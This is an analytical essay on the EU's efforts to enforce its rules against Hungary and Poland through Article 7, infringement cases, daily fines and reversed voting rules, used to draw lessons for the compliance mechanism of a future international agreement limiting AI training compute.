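# Enforcing international AI commitments against a signatory that breaks them: the EU's record with Hungary and Poland

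## What the EU can enforce, and what Hungary and Poland did

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and most require little of their signatories. States may one day accept binding limits, such as a compute threshold, which caps the amount of calculation a developer may use to train an AI system. Any such agreement will need a compliance mechanism, meaning procedures for its members to detect a breach, rule on it and respond. A state that dislikes the limit can stay out or withdraw, which makes its position clear to the others. A defecting signatory is harder to deal with, because it stays in the agreement and breaks the rules while keeping its seat, its vote and its share of the benefits.

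For over a decade, the European Union (EU), a union of 27 states, has faced member governments that break its rules without trying to leave. Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, and Poland under the Law and Justice party, in government from 2015 to 2023, both broke EU rules on courts and asylum. Voters have since removed both governments, and Orbán lost in April 2026 to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). Most of the money the EU withheld from Orbán's government is now on its way to Magyar's. In October the EU lifted the curbs on €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). On 20 November the EU's executive found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a separate payment of €10 billion, according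 to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

The EU has three means of enforcement that no AI agreement between states has: a court whose rulings bind governments, a common budget from which Hungary and Poland both drew more than they paid in, and an executive whose staff routinely pursue breaches. If a government can hold out for years against all three, a treaty with a small secretariat and an annual meeting will probably do worse against the same kind of government. The EU's successes are a weaker guide to what such a treaty could achieve, because a body with no money to pay out cannot withhold any. In one respect, though, the EU is weaker than an ordinary treaty could be, because its members have no legal means of expelling a member.

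### Who decides, and by what vote

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, manages the budget and checks whether states keep the rules. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", is made up of one minister from each state. It decides most laws jointly with the elected European Parliament, and it also votes on many sanctions. The European Council is a separate body in which the heads of state or government meet to settle the largest political questions. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, has the final say on what EU law requires.

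Ministers take most decisions by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a proposal normally passes when at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a no. Opponents can block a proposal if they number at least 13, or if they number at least four and hold more than 35% of the population. Hungary and Poland are two states with about a tenth of the population, so they cannot block a proposal by themselves. The threshold rises to 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, when the proposal comes from someone other than the Commission or the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy.

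Matters that governments regard as sensitive require unanimity, so one state can block a decision. The Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* lists foreign and security policy, the admission of new members and the long-term budget among these matters. An abstention does not block a decision, so a government that wants to stop one has to vote against it openly. Hungary, with about 2% of the EU's population, has the same veto as Germany.

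A majority vote can bind a state that opposed it, but that state may still not comply. In September 2015 ministers decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 refugees from Greece and Italy to other member states. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against. Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court to annul the decision, and the Court refused in 2017. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic still failed to carry it out, and the Court later found all three in breach.

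The EU has three ways to act against a member state that breaks its commitments. The other governments can suspend the state's rights, including its vote, under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union if it seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values. The Commission can take the state to the Court of Justice through the infringement procedure, and the Court can fine the state if it ignores the judgment. The EU can also withhold money until the state follows certain rules, which is known as conditionality.

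### Hungary from 2010, Poland from 2015

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution, which it did the following year. The government also cut the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, removing much of the senior judiciary at once. In January 2012 the Commission opened cases over the judiciary, the data protection authority and the independence of the central bank. The government amended the central bank law to the Commission's satisfaction. It contested the other two cases, and the Court ruled against it in both.

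Hungary's record extends beyond its courts. Klubrádió, a leading opposition radio station, lost its broadcast frequency over what Szabo (2025), in *EU Tools to Enforce the Rule of Law are Struggling*, describes as minor infringements. A 2021 law restricted what schools and broadcasters could show about LGBT people; Magyar's parliament repealed most of it in October 2026. The government also fenced the southern border, held asylum applicants in closed zones there and sent other migrants back across the fence without a proper procedure.

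Corruption in Hungary's public procurement also put the EU's own budget at risk. Szabo, an EU and financial analyst, recounts how businessmen close to the government won EU-funded contracts at inflated prices, some of them without competition. One series of street lighting projects went almost entirely to a company belonging to Orbán's son-in-law. When the EU's anti-fraud office found irregularities in the projects, Hungary withdrew its application for EU funding and used national money instead. Under EU rules, the European money remained available for other projects, so Hungary's share of EU funds was not reduced.

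Law and Justice never had a majority large enough to change Poland's constitution, so it worked by passing ordinary laws and changing who interpreted them. It began with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews legislation. In late 2015 the new majority refused to seat three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and installed its own choices instead. By December 2017 the Commission's first vice-president had counted 13 laws in two years covering the Tribunal, the Supreme Court, the ordinary courts, the prosecution service, the school that trains judges and the National Council for the Judiciary (Timmermans, 2017, *Opening remarks of First Vice-President Frans Timmermans*).

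The last of these bodies chooses Poland's judges. According to DW's *Poland and the EU... It's complicated* (2017), 15 of its 25 members were judges nominated by the courts. The new law let the lower house of parliament choose these members instead. A companion law set up a Supreme Court chamber to discipline judges, and from 2020 a judge could face discipline for questioning whether a colleague's appointment was valid. According to European Sources Online's *Rule of Law*, President Andrzej Duda signed the two laws on 20 December 2017. The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland the same day.

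Both governments had a defence worth taking seriously. They had won elections on programmes of this sort: Fidesz took two-thirds of the seats four times running, and Law and Justice won outright majorities in 2015 and 2019. The Polish government maintained that it had to overhaul the courts and fight corruption in them. In December 2017 it added that its latest changes already met the Commission's expectations, and that it would gladly argue the point before the Court of Justice, which it called independent and impartial. It later dropped this respectful tone toward the Court. Hungary's lawyers told the Court that several of the disputed laws lay outside EU law because they concerned criminal justice or national security.

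The defence has some basis, since the EU treaties leave national security to the states and nobody in Brussels disputes that a country may organise its own courts. But both countries chose to join in 2004, and in Hungary's referendum 84% of valid votes were in favour. An election entitles a government to change national policy but doesn't release the state from a treaty, and the EU has a separate procedure for leaving. The courts are also not a purely national matter, because Polish and Hungarian judges apply EU law and judges elsewhere in the EU have to honour their rulings. On national security, Szabo notes that the Court had already rejected the argument where the link was only indirect. A state that breaks a limit on AI would very likely make the national security argument too.

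The electoral rules also added to the size of the Hungarian mandate. In 2014, Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats with about 45% of the vote, under an electoral law it had written. The same system later worked against Fidesz. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that Tisza won 138 seats with 53% of the vote.

### Why states keep agreements

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about what makes states comply with treaties, and the dispute bears directly on what the EU should have tried. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this by counting, since there is no clear way to score a state like Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They defend the assumption as the more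 useful one for people who draft and run treaties. They expect states to comply because following a settled rule saves officials from weighing the pros and cons each time, states do not usually sign what runs against their interests, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law.

On this view, most states that break a treaty do so innocently, because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or the change takes time. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help, so fines would have achieved nothing. The Chayeses therefore recommend clearer rules, assistance, openness and persuasion over sanctions, which they call "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful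 efficacy". They accept that some breaches are deliberate, such as the radar the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in plain violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States complained for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this doesn't prove much. They compare two school districts, one of which cuts its music budget so that its orchestras rehearse 75% less, yet make about as few mistakes in concert as those in the other district. Perhaps rehearsals are useless, or perhaps the first district's orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little change. The important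 measure is a treaty's depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They work this out with a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs. By cheating, a state makes a one-off gain *g*. The treaty is worth *b* to it in each normal period. If it cheats, the other side suspends the treaty for *T* periods. Let *δ* be the value a state puts on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. Cheating then does not pay as long as

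*g* ≤ *b*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

As the treaty gets deeper, *g* grows faster than *b*, so the suspension has to get longer. With *δ* at 0.95, the cheat loses only 19 periods' worth of benefits (0.95 divided by 0.05) even if the suspension is permanent. In the worked example, where tariffs start at 100%, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no suspension of any length can sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. These figures depend on the assumed utility curves and mean little outside the example, but the general result that deeper agreements need heavier punishment does not depend on them. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating, regardless of the harm to the other members.

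The evidence for this is suggestive but not decisive. Limits on oil discharges from tankers had little effect from 1954 to 1978. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required special ballast tanks and could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues also cite the EU, where the governments that deepened integration in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 strengthened the Court's power to punish violations. But they admit that a few deep arms treaties of the late Cold War had almost no enforcement provisions.

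Hungary and Poland help to separate the two accounts. If Chayes and Chayes are right, the trouble should have come largely from ambiguity. There was some ambiguity, since the EU treaty lists the rule of law among the Union's values without defining it. But patient dialogue should then have narrowed the disagreement, and a Court ruling on a particular law should have settled it. Incapacity is an unlikely explanation for a government that could pass 13 laws on the judiciary in two years. Chayes and Chayes also allow that some states sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with no intention of keeping them. That explanation does not quite fit either, because the governments that took Hungary and Poland into the EU seem to have meant to keep their commitments, unlike their successors.

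Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning implies that the two governments would keep breaking the rules, whatever the courts ruled, until the losses outweighed the gains, and would then comply only as far as they had to. But a fine falls on the national budget, while control of the courts and of public contracts benefits the ruling party, which may value it above any sum the EU could plausibly withhold. Other governments may also be reluctant to impose a heavy penalty. Downs and colleagues suspect that leaders keep penalties in trade agreements low because they expect to break the rules themselves one day, and Szabo reports the same worry among EU governments about Article 7.

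Elections changed the course of both disputes, but neither account gives them much of a role. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom grant in passing that new technology, shifting prices, new ideas and "domestic transitions" have done more for compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Their only objection is that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose. It is much harder to establish whether the EU's pressure helped produce the changes of government in Warsaw and Budapest than whether it hurt.

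## Article 7: suspending a member's vote when an ally can refuse

No EU member has ever lost its vote under Article 7, which people in Brussels call the "nuclear option". Governments wrote the penalty into the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997, when about a dozen countries, most of them formerly communist, were hoping to join. The existing members wanted leverage over any newcomer that returned to authoritarian rule. A state that loses its vote must still obey EU law, including laws the others pass without it.

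### Three decisions

Article 7 provides for three decisions, and the accused state has no vote in any of them.

The mildest measure in Article 7 is a warning, with no penalty, that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the Union's values, which include democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the states can propose it. Ministers in the Council must first hear the accused government, and may send it recommendations. Four-fifths of the states must then agree, which today means 21 of the other 26, so six governments can block the warning. Parliament must also consent, by two-thirds of the votes cast.

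A finding of "serious and persistent breach" is much harder to reach. Only the Commission or a third of the states can propose it, and Parliament must again consent. The heads of state or government, excluding the accused state's, must then agree unanimously. The treaty does not require the warning to come first, so the other governments can suspend a state's vote in two decisions.

Once the leaders have found a breach, ministers can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by qualified majority. The higher threshold of 72% applies, so 19 of the other 26 states must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of those states' population. Suspending a state's rights therefore takes less agreement than finding the breach. The same majority can later ease or lift the suspension.

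Article 7 covers matters that the EU's other instruments cannot. The Commission can sue a government only for breaking EU law, but ministers acting under Article 7 can also examine matters that the treaties leave to the states, as the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025) points out. The file on Hungary covers thirteen areas, including the electoral system, secret surveillance and the segregation of Roma children in schools, according to the *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, and other Hungarian organisations.

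### Two procedures and no vote

The Commission spent almost two years on Poland before it turned to Article 7. In January 2016 it opened a formal dialogue under a framework it had created in 2014 for such cases, and it sent the government a series of recommendations, which Poland rejected. On 20 December 2017 the Commission asked the Council to find a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Ministers held three hearings on Poland in 2018, none for the next two and a half years, and three more between June 2021 and May 2023, but they never voted on the request.

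Poland's case ended because Polish voters changed the government. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, and in February 2024 its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented ministers in Brussels with a plan to restore the independence of the courts. The Commission relied largely on the new government's promises when it withdrew its proposal on 29 May 2024, six years and five months after making it. Little of the law had changed by then. President Duda, who had signed the disputed judicial laws in 2017, was still in office and could veto their repeal.

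Parliament opened the Hungarian procedure on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Hungary challenged the vote at the Court of Justice, arguing that Parliament should have counted the abstentions as votes cast. That would have lowered the majority from 69.5% to 64.6%, short of the required two-thirds. The Court rejected the claim on 3 June 2021. Szabo says Hungary delayed the process by suing. The dates fit, since ministers held two hearings in late 2019 and the next one less than three weeks after the judgment. But the pandemic fell in the same period, and the treaty did not oblige ministers to wait.

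The hearings then became routine. The eighth took place on 27 May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland (2025), and Parliament counted nine by November. After the eighth, ministers decided to maintain the procedure, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU to maintain Article 7 procedure over Hungary's 'rule of law breaches'* (2025). In a November 2025 resolution, passed by 415 votes to 193, the European Parliament complained that the Council had not even tried to determine whether a clear risk existed and had sent Hungary no recommendations. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, the French member who handled the file until 2024, called the result a "fiasco" as she left, according to Agence Europe's *Rule of law in Hungary*.

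The procedure may have worried Orbán more than this record suggests. According to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, the investigative outlet Vsquare reported in late 2025 that he had come to see it as a genuine threat and feared how Tisza could use it in the 2026 campaign. Vsquare relied on anonymous sources close to the government, and if Orbán was worried, he still repaired little. In the same month as Vsquare's report, Parliament judged that things had "further and gravely deteriorated" since 2018.

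### Closing the Hungarian case

Péter Magyar took office in May 2026 and wanted the Article 7 procedure to end quickly. His ministers reported on their plans to the Council on 26 May and 16 June, but the Council did not decide to close the case (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). A week before the June meeting, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners had urged the Council to be cautious. They welcomed the government's promises but noted that few had yet become law. They also noted that Magyar's party, Tisza, like Fidesz before it, held a two-thirds majority with little to restrain it except its own good intentions.

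Later that month, according to Daily News Hungary, Magyar announced that he and Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, had agreed that the procedure "should be closed by autumn". Metsola was more cautious, saying that Parliament was still assessing whether the reforms met its criteria, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026).

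The autumn passed without a decision. To end the case, Parliament has to withdraw its own proposal, which takes the same two-thirds majority as opening it, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part. Genovese (2026) gave the size of each bloc in September in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*. The European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, which includes Tisza, has 184 members. Conservative and far-right groups, which had always regarded the procedure as meddling, have almost 200. Together they are about a hundred votes short, so the outcome depends on the Socialists and the liberals of Renew Europe. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green member in charge of the file, expected her report in early 2027.

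Karóczkai (2026) reports in *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik* that a European Parliament delegation visiting Budapest in late October found many positive changes but still had concerns. A month later the EPP Group argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breached the EU's values. The Socialists disagreed and asked for further reforms. By 7 December the question had become part of the bargaining over Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, when the groups redistribute its senior posts, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). The procedure against Hungary is therefore still open, eight years after it began and seven months after the government that provoked it left office.

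### One ally is enough

In January 2016, before the Commission had accused Poland, Orbán said on Hungarian radio that the EU should not think of sanctions against Poland, because they required unanimity and Hungary would never agree. His government repeated the promise when the Commission triggered Article 7 against Poland in December 2017. In September 2018, on the day Parliament voted to trigger Article 7 against Hungary, the Polish foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions.

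The accused state takes no part in deciding whether it has committed a serious and persistent breach, but all of the other 26 leaders must agree, or at least not object. A single refusal prevents the finding, and without it ministers cannot suspend the state's vote. Hungary and Poland each promised to block a finding against the other, so neither had to persuade anyone of its innocence. Neither gave up much by promising this, since each expected to need the other.

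Hungary lost Poland's protection when Poland's government changed in December 2023, but it still had an ally in Slovakia, where Robert Fico had returned as prime minister two months earlier. In January 2024, while other governments were angry with Orbán for holding up aid to Ukraine, Fico said in Budapest that he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty. An accused state can keep its vote as long as one ally refuses to suspend it, and that ally can change over time.

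This explains why nobody tried to suspend Hungary's vote, but not why ministers never voted on the warning, which Hungary and Poland together could not have blocked. bne IntelliNews attributes the inaction to a lack of support among the states. Szabo reports the fear that a government might one day face the procedure itself, which would account for some of it. Ministers probably also had a tactical reason to avoid a vote. A warning has little force when everybody knows that no penalty can follow, and losing the vote would have given Orbán something close to an acquittal. Hungary also held the Council's rotating presidency, which helps to set the agenda, in the second half of 2024.

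### Ways around the veto

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, proposed in 2016 that the EU act against Hungary and Poland at the same time. The voting rules bar an accused state from voting on its own case. She argued that if both states were accused, neither should be able to vote on the other, and the remaining leaders could reach unanimity without them.

The treaty's wording counts against Scheppele's plan. Its voting rules exclude "the Member State in question", in the singular, which means only Poland when the leaders are judging Poland. Supporters of the plan reply that the drafters did not foresee two offenders, and that a government that votes to shield its accomplice violates members' duty of sincere cooperation with one another. That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose. But a state is supposed to lose its vote at the end of the procedure, after the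 others have found a breach, and the plan would take away part of that vote on the basis of an accusation. A majority could then exclude any state whose vote was inconvenient by accusing it too.

A joint vote on Hungary and Poland would also have been open to legal challenge. The treaty lets the Court of Justice review a finding under Article 7 only on points of procedure, at the request of the accused state, and the Court must rule within a month. It could not have ruled on whether Poland's judges were still independent, but it could have ruled on whether the leaders counted the votes correctly, and the outcome of a joint vote would have depended entirely on that. Governments could have tried a joint vote from September 2018 to May 2024, when both countries were under the procedure, but did not.

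Others have proposed changing the unanimity rule. In 2023 a group of French and German experts recommended a four-fifths majority, and in November of that year Parliament proposed a qualified majority, with the Court deciding whether a breach had occurred. Either change would require a treaty amendment, which every member must ratify, including any that expects to be accused next.

The Court has since opened a way to find a breach of the Union's values without a vote by governments. In April 2026 it ruled against Hungary's 2021 law on LGBT content and found, for the first time, that a state had breached the values themselves as well as particular EU rules. Wahl notes that the judges limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious" breaches. The ruling came nine days after Orbán lost the election, so it is not known how he would have responded.

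### What the high bar protects

The EU's treatment of Austria in 2000 is a good argument for making it hard to take away a state's vote. In February the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government, and the other 14 members cut back their political contacts with Vienna, although Austria had not broken any rule. In September three independent experts reported that the Austrian government respected European values and that the measures would become counterproductive if they continued, and the 14 governments dropped them. The episode led governments to amend Article 7 in the Treaty of Nice, adding the warning about a clear risk so that they would have a milder option in future. They then failed to use that option against Poland and Hungary.

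Governments had already acted against an elected neighbour they disliked, and with a low threshold they might have taken away its vote. The risk is larger because the treaty does not define the values a state can be punished for breaching, politicians judge whether a breach has occurred, and the Court may not review their judgment on its merits. Politicians also protect their allies. The EPP wants the case against Hungary under Tisza closed, and Fidesz sat in the EPP group until 2021, which helped to shelter Orbán for years. If the people deciding a case are this partial, it makes sense to require many of them to agree.

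This argument supports a high bar, though, and the bar need not be unanimity. The Austrian case supports unanimity less than it seems to, because all 14 other governments took part in the measures, so a rule requiring them all to agree might not have protected Austria. The measures ended because of a report by people who had looked at the facts and had no stake in the result. A four-fifths rule would still have required 21 governments of different political colours to agree on Hungary, without letting one ally block them. An independent finding of fact would have protected an innocent state better than a veto, which protects guilty states just as well as innocent ones.

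### Reversing the vote: Spain and Portugal

The standard remedy for a blocking ally is to reverse the vote, so that a sanction takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. Had such a rule applied to Article 7, Hungary and Poland would each have needed the support of most of the Council to block a sanction, instead of a single ally.

The EU has had this rule for public finances since 2011. Euro members are meant to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national income, and ministers used to vote on each step against a state that exceeded the limit. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over it, and the Commission could not get a qualified majority for the next step against them. Ministers put both cases on hold. After the debt crisis, new legislation reversed the voting rule. When ministers have found that a euro country failed to act on its deficit, the Commission recommends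 a fine of 0.2% of national income, and the fine stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days.

Spain and Portugal were the first real test. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5% of national income, against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal had missed its deadline for getting below 3%. On 12 July 2016 ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action. The fines would have been around €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, and a qualified majority was unlikely to form to stop them. But the legislation allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a country gave good reasons. Both countries asked for this, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. Ministers let the recommendation stand in August. In November the Commission dropped a linked plan to freeze some of the two countries' development funds.

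The Commission had reasons for not seeking a fine. Both economies were recovering from a deep recession, Spain had been without a full government since December, and British voters had chosen to leave the EU a month before. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, argued that the public would not have understood even a symbolic penalty. These reasons were fair, but similar ones could be found for almost any country in any year. Under the new rule a few finance ministers could no longer block a sanction by voting against it, but the Commission could prevent one by not proposing it, and governments that wanted leniency knew to lobby the Commission. The EU has never fined a country for its deficit, though it fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 for misreporting a region's figures, an easier case because the facts were clear and the sum was small.

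The same weakness would probably affect a reversed Article 7. The Commission could have proposed a finding of serious and persistent breach against either country at any time, but never did. It also left Parliament to open the Hungarian case.

### Reversing the vote: Iran

The best-known reversed vote outside the EU was part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in exchange the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. The United States and its European partners expected Russia or China to veto the return of sanctions if Iran cheated, so the drafters included a "snapback" that a veto could not block.

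Any state that takes part in the deal can notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the relief from sanctions. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president has to. If the resolution fails, whether for lack of votes or because of a veto, all the old sanctions come back at the end of the 30 days, so a permanent member can't use its veto to keep them off.

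The first attempt to use resolution 2231 to restore UN sanctions on Iran failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to do so. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it gave notice of a breach by Iran, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but hardly any other country followed.

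France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the deal when they gave notice of the snapback on 28 August 2025. Iran had begun exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, and was by then far past them. It had enriched more than 400 kg of uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It had also restricted international inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to postpone the snapback if Iran let the inspectors back, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they found its response insufficient. They also had little time left, because the snapback mechanism was due to expire on 18 October.

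On 19 September the UN Security Council voted on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Four members were in favour (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine were against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions, including an arms embargo and a ban on enriching uranium, returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September. The process took 30 days, as designed, and Iran's powerful friends Russia and China could not stop it.

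Russia and China refused to recognise the return of UN sanctions on Iran. They argued that the three European countries had themselves broken the deal by keeping some of their own sanctions past the agreed date in 2023, and had skipped its steps for resolving disputes. In October they joined Iran in a letter declaring that resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired. They also resisted reviving the UN committee and the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days, but China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, had no intention of enforcing the UN's. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals, and in November it ended an inspections agreement it had signed only in September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so it is hard to say what the sanctions might have achieved by themselves.

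As its drafters intended, the snapback prevented any one ally from blocking the decision. But the Security Council has no customs officers, so UN sanctions work only as far as governments apply them. The World Trade Organization's process broke down at the appeal stage. Since 1995 its members have automatically accepted a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, vote to reject it. The United States could not block the rulings, so it blocked the appointment of judges to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges.

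### The question for an AI agreement

States that agree on a compute threshold will have to decide who votes on a breach, and the draft treaties differ on this. If the members vote, they need to settle how many votes a finding requires and whether a close partner of the accused state can vote. The accused will often have such a partner, since a government may train its models in another member's data centres or on another member's chips. Inspectors could make the finding instead, with members voting only on whether to overturn it. Someone would still have to start the case, and might find reasons not to, as the Commission did in July 2016.

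The members must also decide what happens while they disagree. The Polish procedure lasted six years and five months, but a training run above the threshold may take only a few months. Hungary kept its vote throughout its own procedure. An AI agreement could instead cut off the accused state's access to chips, for example, until the others vote to restore it. That only works if the states that make the chips cooperate. The governments with the most computing capacity, whose signatures matter most, are also the most likely to be accused, so they have the most reason to insist on a rule that lets one ally block a penalty.

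## Court rulings and daily fines against Poland and Hungary

No government can veto a case at the Court of Justice. The Commission alone decides whether to sue a member state, and the judges rule by majority. Allied governments can send lawyers to argue for the accused state, but they have no vote. The Commission opens hundreds of these cases every year, mostly over national laws that were late or implemented an EU rule incorrectly, and it settles the great majority before they reach a judge. It used the same procedure against Poland and Hungary, whose governments had broken the rules on purpose, and the Court imposed the largest daily fines it had ever imposed.

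### From formal notice to fine

The infringement procedure begins with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission describes the suspected breach and gives the state time to reply, usually two months. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which states the breach in legal detail and sets a deadline for ending it. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission may refer the case to the Court, but it cannot raise complaints there that it left out of the letters. Another member state may also sue, after taking its complaint to the Commission and giving it three months to respond.

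A state that loses must comply without delay, but the first judgment normally brings no fine. The one exception, according to *Asylum policy* (2024), a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is that the Court can immediately fine a state that has not told the Commission how it turned an EU directive into national law. In all other cases, the Commission has to send a new formal notice and sue again for failure to comply with the judgment. The Court can then impose a lump sum for the time already lost and a daily penalty until the state complies. The Commission suggests the amounts, using a formula based on the seriousness and length of the breach and the country's ability to pay, but the judges can choose others.

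A state therefore has several chances to comply before it is fined. This is sensible for the confused or under-resourced governments that Chayes and Chayes had in mind, but it also lets a government with no intention of complying break the rules for several years without a fine.

### Interim orders

While a case is pending, the party that brought it can ask the Court for an interim order. The Court's Vice-President usually decides alone. The applicant has to show that its case is arguable, that serious and irreparable harm would happen before the final judgment without the order, and that its interests outweigh the other side's. The order binds the state immediately.

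The treaty does not mention fines for disobeying an interim order, and the Court first claimed the power to impose them in a dispute over logging. The Commission sued Poland in July 2017 over logging in Białowieża, an ancient forest on the border with Belarus, and a week later the Court's Vice-President ordered a halt. Poland kept logging, saying it was protecting the public from dying trees. In November the Court warned that further logging would bring a fine of at least €100,000 a day. Poland withdrew its heavy machines and never had to pay.

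The Court was almost as quick in 2018, after Law and Justice cut the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, removing more than a third of them. The Commission sued on 2 October. On 19 October the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to let the judges return, and they were back at work within days. Parliament changed the law in November, and the Court did not impose a fine.

### Poland's disciplinary chamber

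Law and Justice resisted much harder over the Supreme Court chamber that disciplined judges. In April 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the chamber to stop hearing disciplinary cases against judges. The government read the order narrowly, and the chamber kept lifting judges' immunity from prosecution, which also let it suspend them. In November 2020 it lifted the immunity of Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge and well-known critic of the government, and suspended him.

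The Commission sued again on 1 April 2021, over the December 2019 law that exposed judges to discipline for questioning a colleague's appointment. On 14 July the Vice-President ordered Poland to suspend the disputed provisions, along with the chamber's remaining powers over judges. Poland did not comply, and its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that such orders did not bind the country. On 27 October the Vice-President imposed a penalty of €1 million a day from 3 November. The justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, said Poland should not pay any of it.

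Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 and replaced it with a Chamber of Professional Liability. President Duda chose its 11 members from a random shortlist of 33, and several of them had been appointed to the Supreme Court through the politicised National Council of the Judiciary. Even so, the new chamber let Tuleya return to his courtroom in November 2022. Poland asked the Court to end the penalty, and in April 2023 the Vice-President halved it, finding that the new law carried out the interim order to a significant degree, according to the CJEU's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025).

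The daily penalty against Poland ended on 5 June 2023, when the Court ruled for the Commission. Under the order, it ran until Poland complied or, failing that, until the final judgment, so it stopped accruing even though Poland had still not fully complied. To restart the fines, the Commission would have had to bring a second case against Poland for ignoring the judgment. Law and Justice lost its majority in October, before any such case could have got far.

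The penalty ran for 579 days and came to about €557 million before interest. It is hard to say how much it contributed to the reform, because Poland's money from the EU's recovery fund, a far larger sum, also depended on abolishing the same chamber.

### The Turów mine

Turów is an open-cast mine in the south-western corner of Poland, near the Czech and German borders. It supplies lignite, a low-grade coal, to the power station beside it. Poland extended the mine's permit by six years without assessing the environmental impact, and people in nearby Czech villages feared for their groundwater. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland at the EU's Court of Justice, a step EU governments very rarely take against each other. On 21 May the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to stop mining immediately until the Court had decided the case.

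Poland did not stop mining, so the Czechs asked for a penalty of €5 million a day, and on 20 September the Vice-President set one of €500,000. Poland kept mining while the two governments negotiated, and they settled on 3 February 2022. Poland agreed to pay €45 million in compensation, build an underground barrier to protect the water and fund local environmental projects, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024). The Czech Republic withdrew its case. On the same day, one of the Court's advocates general, who advise the judges before they rule, concluded that Poland had broken EU law by skipping the assessment, but the Court never ruled on the question.

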